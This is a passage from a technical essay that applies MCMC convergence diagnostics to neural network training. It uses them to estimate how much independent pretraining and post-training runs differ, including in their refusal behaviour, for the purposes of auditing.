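The loss fell throughout. A made-up example shows how two models' predictions can diverge while both models improve. Suppose the next word is always "yes" or "no", and the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 in context A and 0.1 in context B, which are equally common. At first, both models have learned only the overall frequency and predict 0.5 in both contexts. Then model 1 learns context A and model 2 learns context B. Finally, each model learns the other context.

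| Stage | Loss of each model | Divergence between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both know only the frequency | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each has learned a different context | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Both have learned both contexts | 0.33 | 0 |

The early agreement between the Pythia models resembles the dip in R-hat when chains draw together before they spread out. At step 256 the models agreed because they had all learned roughly the same table of word frequencies and had not yet learned most of what distinguishes a language model from that table. The later spread has a different meaning, because MCMC chains should spread out until they cover the target, whereas language models that fitted the true distribution of text perfectly would all make the same predictions.

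In the final phase, seeds of larger models came back together faster, while those of the smallest size ended training about as far apart as they had started. Behind the average, there were also large differences between words. Frequent words and function words such as "the" settled best. For rare tokens, the seeds disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This comparison is a little harsh, since untrained models agree only because they all predict almost nothing, but it does mean that training had not brought the models to a shared answer.

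Frequent tokens can dominate an average. Suppose divergence falls from 0.4 to 0.1 on the most common 90% of tokens but rises from 1 to 2 on the other 10%. The average falls from 0.46 to 0.29, which looks like convergence. An auditor interested in unusual requests or technical terms should measure agreement on those inputs separately.

Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a test of grammar, and the later phases also appeared in BERT models. They caution that the fastest changes happened while the learning rate was still rising, which might have affected the timing. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the result is at best suggestive of how current systems behave.

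### Fifty pretraining runs

The Pythia models in that study belong to a larger collection. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Each seed set the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints.

They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

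κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two sets of answers match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. On two science benchmarks, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the models initially chose the same wrong default answer.

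They also compared each model's answers with those of its own final checkpoint. This self-consistency was about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000 and then rose until the end. Some rise is inevitable, since the last checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself. Even so, the two measures together show that each run settled on its own answers without moving closer to the other runs. In R-hat terms, the variance within runs shrank while the variance between them did not, so checking only one run would have suggested convergence.

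Average accuracy was much more stable. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for models of its size. They found only two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, and both had shown sudden spikes in their loss. The rule can easily miss outliers among ten runs. If two runs were equally poor and the other eight identical, the poor runs would inflate the standard deviation so much that neither could be more than two standard deviations below the mean, however bad they were.

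Training maps gave independent evidence about the same two runs. The stable runs' maps were straight sequences of states, whereas the outliers' maps had forks, where a run went back to an earlier state. The outliers left the usual sequence well before their scores dropped. For the 410-million-parameter models, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regression had four free predictors and only ten runs. Four random predictors would explain 44% on average, and the two outliers accounted for much of the variance.

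A map would be most useful if it could identify a bad run early. When van der Wal and colleagues used only part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for a reliable prediction. By then, a developer could simply finish the run and test it.

### Coupled chains

Coupling two MCMC chains gives a stronger test than watching one. The chains share random numbers, but each on its own is an ordinary run of the sampler. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, 2017) describes how to make such chains meet.

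Suppose each chain proposes its next position from a bell curve centered on its current one. The analyst draws the two proposals jointly, so that they are identical as often as the overlap between the curves allows. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the proposals match 32% of the time when the chains are 1 apart and 92% of the time when they are 0.1 apart. Both chains then use the same random number to decide whether to accept. If both accept the same proposal, they have met, and they stay together because they share all later random numbers.

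Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, used the meeting time of two chains to bound how far a chain is from its target. Chain X starts L steps before chain Y, and the meeting time τ is the first t at which X_t = Y_{t−L}. Let π_t be the distribution of a chain after t steps and π the target. Their total variation distance, d(π_t, π), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

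The argument is short. The distance from π_t to the target is at most the sum of the distances covered in successive jumps of L steps. Each of these distances is at most the probability that X and the delayed Y still differ at that point. Adding up the probabilities gives

d(π_t, π) ≤ E[ max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉) ]

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose L = 100 and five pairs of chains meet at steps 150, 180, 240, 320 and 450. For t = 200, the terms are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the estimated bound is 0.6. For t = 300 it is 0.2, and from t = 350 it is zero. Five pairs are far too few in practice. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (2020) used 500, and looked for the first step at which the estimate fell below 0.01.

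This is more informative than a trace plot because it covers the whole distribution rather than one chosen quantity. But the bound involves an average over all possible pairs of chains, and the analyst sees only some of them. Jacob and colleagues tested a target with equal peaks at −4 and +4, using small proposed moves and 1,000 pairs of chains. They estimated the probability of a value above 3. The true probability is 0.421.

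| Starting points (centred on 10) | Average meeting time | 99% of pairs met by | 95% interval for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10 | 769 steps | 9,186 steps | 0.397 to 0.430 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 9 steps | 35 steps | 0.799 to 0.816 |

The chains with narrowly spread starting points met quickly because they all fell into the right-hand peak. When Jacob and colleagues added 9,000 more pairs, a few chains crossed to the other peak before meeting, and the interval from the new pairs was wider, from −0.353 to 1.595. An interval that wide is useless as an estimate, but it does reveal the problem.

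Rare crossings can greatly raise the true bound and still be missing from the sample. If one pair in 3,000 crosses over, a set of 1,000 pairs includes no crossing 72% of the time. If pairs that cross then take 100,000 steps to meet, they add about 33 to the true bound when L = 1, although a total variation distance can never exceed 1. Biswas and colleagues found that a lag of L = 18,000 helped in a similar example. The first chain had time to visit both peaks before the second one started, and 1,000 pairs gave about the same bound as 10,000.

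A poor coupling can also make a good sampler look slow. Jacob and colleagues started some chains from the target, so they needed no warmup. With one coupling, the average meeting time still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. A different coupling of the same sampler brought the growth close to linear. So although quick meetings in many well-spread pairs are good evidence of convergence, slow meetings may only reflect a poor coupling.

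Li and Xie applied the idea to SGD. They ran two copies from different initial weights, fed them the same batches, and tracked the distance between them. For one weight with a quadratic loss, the shared noise cancels when one update is subtracted from the other, which leaves

D_{t+1} = (1 − ha)D_t

With h = 0.1 and a = 1, the distance between the copies falls to a thousandth of its initial value in 66 steps. The copies never meet exactly, but Li and Xie prove that this distance bounds how far SGD is from its long-run distribution. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning a single valley that curves upwards everywhere.

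They also tried the method on a ResNet-18 image classifier, which does not meet that condition. Test accuracy seemed to level off around epoch 75, but cutting the learning rate at that point brought little improvement. The coupled runs triggered the cut at epoch 145, and accuracy rose to 94%. Here too, a plateau was a poor guide to when a phase of training had finished. The threshold for the distance measure was 0.95, so the trigger does not show that the two networks had nearly met. Two networks can also get closer because both sets of weights shrink, without approaching the same solution.

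### Small changes to a training run

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used almost the same set-up to ask a different question. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then finished training both with identical batches and identical random changes to the images, so any difference at the end had to come from the change in weights. They measured the loss barrier between the two trained networks.

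For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

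Reordering neurons by weight matching did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned different functions, although they accept that a better alignment might exist. The networks' internal activations also differed, which supports their view. Jordan's finding that a tiny change to one initial weight had nearly the same effect as a new seed supports it too.

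The curvature of the loss explains why shared randomness brings some pairs of copies together and drives others apart. Near any point, each step multiplies the gap between two copies by about 1 − ha, where h is the step size and a is the local curvature. The gap therefore shrinks in a valley, where a is positive, and grows on a ridge, where a is negative. In the Helsinki landscape, the curvature is 512 at the bottom of each valley and −256 at the top of the ridge. With a step size of 0.001, a small gap roughly halves at each step in a valley but grows by about a quarter on the ridge. Copies that start at −0.001 and +0.001 end in different valleys, 2 apart, while copies that start at 0.9 and 1.1 finish together. A small push can therefore change which valley a run ends in, but only before the run has entered one.

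The ridge is too simple a model of real networks. The gap on the ridge grows exponentially at first, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training.

Curvature only partly explains why the two experiments support different conclusions. An MCMC sampler leaves its target distribution unchanged by design, so when coupled chains reliably meet, the analyst knows which distribution they have reached. A training recipe has no such guarantee, so if two copies of a training run end up together, the auditor learns only that this particular change did not matter, and the networks could still share a flaw.

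Separation also does not show that training has failed to converge in the statistical sense. Suppose a recipe leads to solution A in 80% of runs and solution B in 20%. Changing one weight might send one run from A to B without changing either percentage. The experiment measures how sensitive a single run is to a small change, not how often the recipe produces each solution.

Perturbing a run can help an auditor find out when an outcome becomes fixed. The auditor could copy the run at several checkpoints, perturb the copies, finish training them and compare their behaviour. If copies made after the first tenth of training all refuse the same requests, the first tenth probably determined those refusals. The auditor should compare behaviour directly instead of relying on loss barriers.

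Fine-tuning is generally more stable than training from random weights, but more pretraining does not always increase that stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint produced the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. A developer therefore cannot assume that a longer-trained base model will make post-training results more repeatable.

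## Sampling around a finished network

Kwok and colleagues perturbed networks during training. Researchers can also start an MCMC sampler at the final weights after training and sample the region around them. The draws belong to a single training run, so their variance can serve as the missing within-run variance W. Bayesian statisticians do this to improve predictions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, do it to measure the shape of the loss landscape near a trained network.

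### Chains that start from trained networks

Sommer and colleagues saw chains with random starts get stuck in networks with ReLU neurons. If a random start leaves many of these neurons inactive, with an output of zero, the network fits badly and no nearby setting fits better. To avoid this, they trained several networks in the ordinary way, ran a chain from each, and pooled the draws. These chains needed only 100 warmup steps, compared with 10,000 for the best chains with random starts.

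They compared the pooled draws with an ordinary ensemble, which averages the trained networks' predictions without sampling. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. The score is their LPPD measure, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Error, ensemble | Error, 1,000 draws | Score, ensemble | Score, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Bike sharing | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
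| Concrete | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| Protein | 0.77 | 0.70 | −1.05 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.55 | 3.08 |

The score improved on every dataset. On the airfoil data it improved by 0.39, which means the predictions gave the true answers about 1.5 times as much probability density on a typical test example. The error improved less consistently. On the concrete data it was 0.70 after 100 draws, more than twice the ensemble's, and fell to 0.31 after 1,000 draws.

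Good predictions are weak evidence that these chains have converged. A chain that starts at a good solution predicts well from its first draw, and with one draw per chain the method is the same as the ensemble. The chains are also unlikely to move between distant solutions, so the share of pooled draws near each solution reflects the seed population rather than the posterior.

### Faster samplers and the bias of the start

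Sampling still took far more computing time than training the starting networks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) replaced the No-U-Turn Sampler with one that moves through weight space at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change direction. The new sampler omits the usual accept-or-reject step, which would force it to take smaller steps as the number of parameters grows. It was up to ten times as fast, and its predictions were at least as good.

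The paper attributes the error in the predictions to three sources: the starting points, the finite step size and the limited number of draws. Using trained networks as starting points reduces the first error but doesn't eliminate it. The paper advises against sampling directly from these points because they lie at the bottom of a valley, outside the "typical set", the region where nearly all draws from the posterior fall.

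A bell curve in many dimensions shows why. Suppose a posterior has 10,000 independent parameters, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all of them are zero, but a typical draw is √10,000, or 100, away from that point, and practically no draw comes closer than 95. A chain that starts at the peak is therefore far from the typical draws, and its early draws have too low a loss. To correct for this, the 2025 method runs 50,000 warmup steps before 10,000 sampling steps. These counts are not comparable with the earlier 100, since one No-U-Turn step can require many gradient computations. However, the argument for 100 steps was based on predictive performance, and a chain can predict well without leaving its starting region.

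The 2025 method computes every gradient on the full dataset, which takes too much computation for large models. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use small batches instead. They prove that batch noise shifts the long-run distribution if it is stronger in some directions than in others, and they correct for this by rescaling each weight according to its estimated noise. In a ten-dimensional test with a known answer, the correction cut the squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the full-data sampler. They acknowledge a "residual approximation bias", which comes from the approximate correction, not the starting point, so a longer warmup would not remove it.

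Sampling still improved the predictions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 90.0% for an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks to 91.4% with sampling. For a 22-million-parameter image transformer on another dataset, it rose from 76.9% to 77.3%.

### The local learning coefficient

How far the loss rises among typical draws is informative in its own right. In singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, it measures how tightly the data constrain a network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this quantity through volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks,

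V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

With one weight, the volume is the width of an interval. If the loss is w², it stays below ε for weights between −√ε and √ε. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4).

| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
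| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the quadratic interval by a factor of 10 but the quartic one by only about 3.2. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a λ of 0. If all d weights have independent quadratic effects, λ is d/2, the largest possible value. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss (u + v)², which depends only on their sum, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

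Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate λ from draws around the trained weights w*:

λ̂ = nβ × (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here n is the number of examples, β is an inverse temperature, and E is the average over draws from

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The last term keeps the sampler near w*, and a larger γ keeps it closer. Without this term, the loss w² averages 1/(2nβ) and the loss w⁴ averages 1/(4nβ), so the estimator returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

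The usual sampler is SGLD, which adds random noise z to a gradient step of size h:

w ← w − (h/2)[nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √h z

The tether can change the estimate greatly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for a small language model. With these settings, the estimate for w² is 30/(60 + 300), or 0.083, and for w⁴ it is about 0.001. The two estimates are in the right order but far from the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured one trained model repeatedly and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. It recommends keeping the settings fixed when comparing estimates, and an auditor comparing seeds should do the same.

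### How users check the sampler

The most common check is a trace plot of the loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tunes the sampler until it is stable at every checkpoint of interest, then inspects the loss traces. *Patterning* (2026) reports that larger step sizes made sampling unstable in one experiment, so it used a small step and 5,000 draws in each of four chains. But if the step is too small, the sampler hardly moves, so the trace is very flat and λ̂ stays near zero.

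Many studies run four or more chains per network and compare them. Gelman and Rubin advised starting chains from widely dispersed points, but these chains all start from the same weights, so they can give similar results simply because none has moved far. The chain-wise R-hat can detect a chain that is still drifting, but not one that has missed part of the region.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) uses a more specific criterion. It runs four chains of 3,000 steps after 500 warmup steps and compares the running result with the final one. The two must be more similar than different machines are to each other. Among 2,216 machines, the most similar pair scored 0.995, so a running result that scores 0.999 against the final one is accurate enough to tell machines apart. An auditor could likewise require sampling error to be smaller than the differences between seeds. One weakness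 of the comparison is that the running result must eventually match the final one even if the sampler is biased.

Tests with known answers can reveal such a bias. *From Global to Local* uses deep linear networks, stacks of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, because mathematicians can calculate their λ exactly. Plain SGLD gave nearly correct averages at some step sizes, but many of its chains diverged at those step sizes. It also consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima. A version called RMSPropSGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

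The same paper tried both samplers on a small language model whose true λ is unknown. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without any obvious warning. An estimate above d/2 is a useful sign of error, since the true λ cannot exceed d/2.

Ji and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the draws may not be local at all. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether to the trained weights was tight enough to prevent this, it determined the draws almost entirely. A flat loss trace would not reveal either fault.

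Their alternative is to define the allowed region explicitly. They varied one component of the model at a time and accepted only changes that kept the model's predictions almost the same and shifted its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. When they changed weights by about 10% of their typical size, all 256 draws stayed inside this region in 88.5% of cases. At 20%, this fell to 52%. Inside the region, the loss was so close to quadratic that they could calculate the estimate from its curvature without sampling. The estimate kept rising as they lowered the temperature, so it did not settle on one value of λ for each component.

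They also tested whether local geometry shows which components matter. They ranked components by λ̂ and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on a synthetic bracket-matching task, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. An auditor should therefore check this correlation on the inputs of interest.

### Susceptibilities across seeds

The same local draws can show which parts of a network support which predictions. Baker and colleagues do this with susceptibilities. For a component C and a particular next token, the susceptibility is

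χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

where φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only C's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the overall loss. Suppose half the draws change nothing, and the other half raise the overall loss by 0.1 and the token's loss by 0.5. The covariance is 0.01, so χ is −0.01. Damage to the component hurts this token more than average, which suggests that the component helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component makes the token less likely.

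Baker and colleagues studied four copies of a three-million-parameter transformer from earlier work, each with a different training seed. Each copy had two layers of eight attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They looked for groups of heads whose susceptibilities varied together. In all four copies, one such pattern picked out the induction circuit, a set of heads that continues repeated sequences, for instance by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". An earlier study had located the heads in this circuit, which sat in different places (0:1 means head 1 in layer 0):

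| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, so comparing head 1:6 across seeds would have been misleading. The number of heads in each role also varied, which reordering cannot explain.

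This is good evidence that the four runs learned the same mechanism, but it is a common one that the researchers already knew about. In the first copy, the pattern that revealed it accounted for less than 2% of the variance in either layer. A rarer mechanism, such as a response to unusual prompts, could easily produce a pattern too faint to notice. Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling.

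*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) mapped the susceptibilities of many tokens in the same four models. Tokens of the same type, such as word endings or digits, tended to appear in the same parts of the map for every seed, with some differences. The mapping method does not preserve large-scale distances, and the seeds were compared mostly by eye, so the comparison does not give an auditor a measure of how much the runs differ. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) found hundreds of interpretable patterns in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and this structure persisted in models of other sizes.

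Researchers have since applied the method to much larger networks. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities in a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other models. Cost may limit comparisons between seeds at this scale. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on one checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, so one checkpoint from each of ten seeds would cost about $50,000, in addition to training.

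### What local draws leave out

Local draws give an auditor a value of W, but, as with any short walk from a finished network, that value depends on the sampler's settings. Near a quadratic minimum with curvature a, the variance of a weight is

1/(nβa + γ)

If the weight does not affect the training loss, a is zero and the variance is 1/γ, which depends only on the auditor's choice of γ. Suppose a model's response to a jailbreak depends roughly linearly on such a weight. Cutting γ to a quarter of its value would then quadruple W and lower an R-hat of 2.2 to 1.4, even though the networks had not changed. Comparing W between networks under identical settings is safer, for example to find one whose refusals change unusually easily when its weights move slightly.

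Even a perfect local sampler gives no information about distant solutions. In the Helsinki landscape, draws around +1 have a standard deviation of about 0.044, and the other valley is 2 away. The tether makes a crossing even less likely, by design. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, set γ so that the draws cover one minimum but exclude others nearby. If one training run in fifty would have a flaw and ten runs all lack it, a million draws around those ten networks will not reveal it unless a flawed solution lies right beside one of them.

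## How many independent runs an audit has

Ten networks that share a base model can provide less information than ten independent runs because they tend to resemble one another. Successive draws from an MCMC chain also tend to be similar, so analysts estimate how many independent draws would provide as much information as the chain.

### Effective sample size

The mean of S independent draws has a standard error of σ/√S, where σ is the standard deviation of the target. Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo standard error, because it comes from the finite length of the simulation and not from the data. Correlated draws carry less information, so N of them have an effective sample size of

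ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_t)

where ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart and the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Monte Carlo standard error is then σ/√ESS. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring draws and 0.9ᵗ between draws t steps apart. The sum is 9, so 4,000 draws are worth 4,000/19, or about 210. With σ = 1 the standard error is 0.069, more than four times the 0.016 that independent draws would give.

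A stuck chain can still look efficient on its own. Vehtari and colleagues therefore estimate the correlations from all the chains together:

ρ_t = 1 − (W − A_t)/V

Here W is the variance within chains, V is the pooled variance, and A_t is the average across chains of each chain's variance times its autocorrelation at lag t. In the earlier example of four chains stuck at two peaks, W was 0.25 and V was 1.58. Even if the draws inside each chain are independent, so that A_t is zero, this formula gives a correlation of 0.84 at every lag. The 4,000 draws are therefore equivalent to about 2.4 independent draws. Adding up separate estimates for the four chains would have given 4,000. Vehtari and colleagues note that when chains are stuck, their estimate of the effective sample size is close to the number of distinct modes the chains found.

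An effective sample size applies to one quantity, and the same draws can have a much smaller effective sample size for the tails of a distribution than for its centre. Suppose 200 of a chain's 4,000 draws lie in a tail, but they come from only five visits of 40 steps each. The estimated tail probability of 5% is then based on about five independent events. Its relative error is about 45% (1/√5), compared with 7% for 200 independent draws.

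To measure this, Vehtari and colleagues replace each draw with 1 if it falls below a chosen quantile and 0 otherwise, then compute the effective sample size of the ones and zeros. Their tail-ESS is the smaller of the values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. They also recommend a total effective sample size of at least 400 before relying on R-hat. Tail estimates are still rough with 400 effective draws. By their method, anywhere from about 3.5% to 7% of the target distribution could lie below the sample's 5% quantile.

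Audits have far fewer runs than that, and the tail often matters most. Ten independent runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of a recipe's networks, though their average might still be quite accurate.

### Chains that share a starting point

*Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of R-hat for simulations with hundreds or thousands of very short chains. Graphics processors can run such simulations quickly. In the paper's first example, 512 chains took only about 20% longer to run than four. After warmup, a single draw from each of the 512 chains was enough to reach the target accuracy, whereas four chains needed 600 to 700 draws each. Ordinary R-hat was still above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain, regardless of the number of chains, because it compares the means of single chains, which agree closely only if each chain is long.

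Margossian and colleagues instead compare groups of chains. All the chains in a group start at the same point and then run independently. If B is the variance of the group means and W is the average variance within a group,

nested R-hat = √(1 + B/W)

With M chains per group and one draw from each chain, the expected values of B and W have the ratio

B/W = 1/M + b/w

where b is the variance that the starting points still contribute and w is the variance among chains with the same start. The term 1/M is ordinary noise in a group mean and shrinks as the groups grow. The term b/w does not shrink with more chains, because every chain in a group inherits the same start. It falls only when the chains run long enough to forget where they began.

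With 16 groups of 128 chains, nested R-hat is about √(1 + 1/128), or 1.0039, if the chains no longer depend at all on their starting points. It is 1.053 if the starting points still contribute a tenth as much variance as the chains themselves. Margossian and colleagues set their threshold for this design at about 1.004, barely above the value expected from noise alone.

The chains in each group must start at the same point. If they started at different points, averaging would hide the influence of those points, and the group means could agree while every chain was still far from the target. When Margossian and colleagues tried this, nested R-hat was barely related to the true error.

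The number of groups also matters more than the total number of chains when the target has several modes. Suppose there are two modes, each group is equally likely to start near either one, and no chain crosses between them. With two groups of 1,024 chains, both groups miss the same mode half the time. If the same 2,048 chains are split into 16 groups of 128, all the groups miss the same mode in only about one in 33,000 simulations.

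The earlier design for language models, with several post-training runs on each of several base models, has the same structure. Each base model is a shared starting point, and each finished assistant is a single draw. Nested R-hat then tests whether post-training has erased the differences between base models. A value near √(1 + 1/M) would mean that it has, at least for the behaviour measured. A high value means that several assistants from one base model count as fewer independent runs than their number. It does not mean that training has failed, because post-training, unlike MCMC, is not meant to remove the influence of the starting point.

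### Refusal rates in 150 assistants

Chang and colleagues used almost exactly this design to study refusals. They took 25 pretraining datasets, each with three publicly released billion-parameter base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each base model the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 assistants. Since only the dataset and the seeds varied, each dataset defines one training recipe.

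Every assistant answered the same 3,212 prompts 20 times each, and a classifier judged which answers were refusals. An assistant's refusal rates on all the prompts made up its refusal profile. Chang and colleagues measured how strongly the profiles of two assistants were correlated.

With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical assistants would not have a correlation of exactly 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated each profile's reliability by comparing the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones. They then divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.80 and both profiles have a reliability of 0.95, the corrected value is 0.84.

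| What two assistants share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 |
| The recipe and the pretraining seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| The recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Even unrelated assistants had fairly similar profiles, partly because nearly all models refuse some of the same prompts. When Chang and colleagues subtracted estimates of this general difficulty on a subset of the prompts, the effect of sharing a base model grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

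The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Given one assistant from each of the 75 base models, Chang and colleagues matched all of the second assistants to their base models by profile alone. Identifying the dataset was much harder. They matched 24 of 50 assistants to the right dataset, where guessing would have matched two.

The main result also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with a different set of safety data. The classifier is the weakest part of the evidence because it missed many refusals. It counted 52.8% of answers as non-refusals, and a check against human labels lowered this figure to 27.8%. An error that affects all the assistants alike would distort the average more than the correlations. Human labels on a small sample of answers from four assistants also showed closer agreement between assistants with the same base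 model. The difference in correlation was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 from the classifier.

Earlier research on BERT suggested the opposite for ordinary language tasks. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhong and colleagues in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected a model's predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did. The difference may be partly because the seed for fine-tuning BERT usually sets the initial weights of a small classifier added for the task, while the post-training seed in the refusal study changed only the order of the examples. The effect of each seed also depends on the behaviour being measured, since measures of gender bias in BERT depended mostly on the pretraining seed.

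Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a similar influence of the base model on 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a question mentions an irrelevant number. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. The 12 resulting models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data, with scores of 0.104 and 0.028 on a standard measure of group separation, where higher is better. The result supports giving weight to the base model, but OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as in their random choices, so it cannot show how much two pretraining runs of the same recipe would differ.

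### Running the same seed again

A developer might try to recreate a base model by pretraining again with the recorded seed. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one of their base models, on their own hardware, with the same code, data, initial weights and data order. They gave all three versions the same post-training.

The assistants built on different versions had an average correlation of 0.844 (95% interval 0.835 to 0.853). For this recipe, the average was 0.814 across different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for assistants with the same base model. Repeating the seed therefore raised the average by 0.030, less than a fifth of the 0.171 that sharing a base model adds. The two new versions differed from each other about as much as from the original, so the change of hardware does not explain the differences.

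Chang and colleagues also trained base models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original. The average correlation was 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Tiny differences in the order of arithmetic are enough to lead a run to a different result, and Kwok and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed one initial weight.

A second run with the same seed is therefore nearly as informative to an auditor as a run with a new seed. A recorded seed is also a poor substitute for the saved weights, because no one can use it to reproduce the model the developer tested. This evidence comes from reruns of a single base model. The intervals account for the choice of prompts, but not for the possibility that another base model would be easier to reproduce.

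### What ten post-training seeds are worth

The dataset had much more influence on how often an assistant refused than on which prompts it refused. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in average refusal rates between three sources:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model, within a dataset | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

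They did not convert these shares into an effective number of runs, but the calculation is short. Let b be the variance due to the base model and w the variance due to the post-training seed. The average of n fully independent runs, each with its own pretraining, has a variance of (b + w)/n. The average of k post-training runs on one base model has a variance of b + w/k, because all of them share the same base model. Setting the two equal gives

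n = (b + w)/(b + w/k)

With b = 32, w = 19 and k = 10, n is 51/33.9, or about 1.5. Ten post-training seeds on one base model therefore estimate the recipe's average refusal rate about as precisely as one and a half independent runs would. More seeds would hardly help, since n cannot exceed 51/32, or about 1.6.

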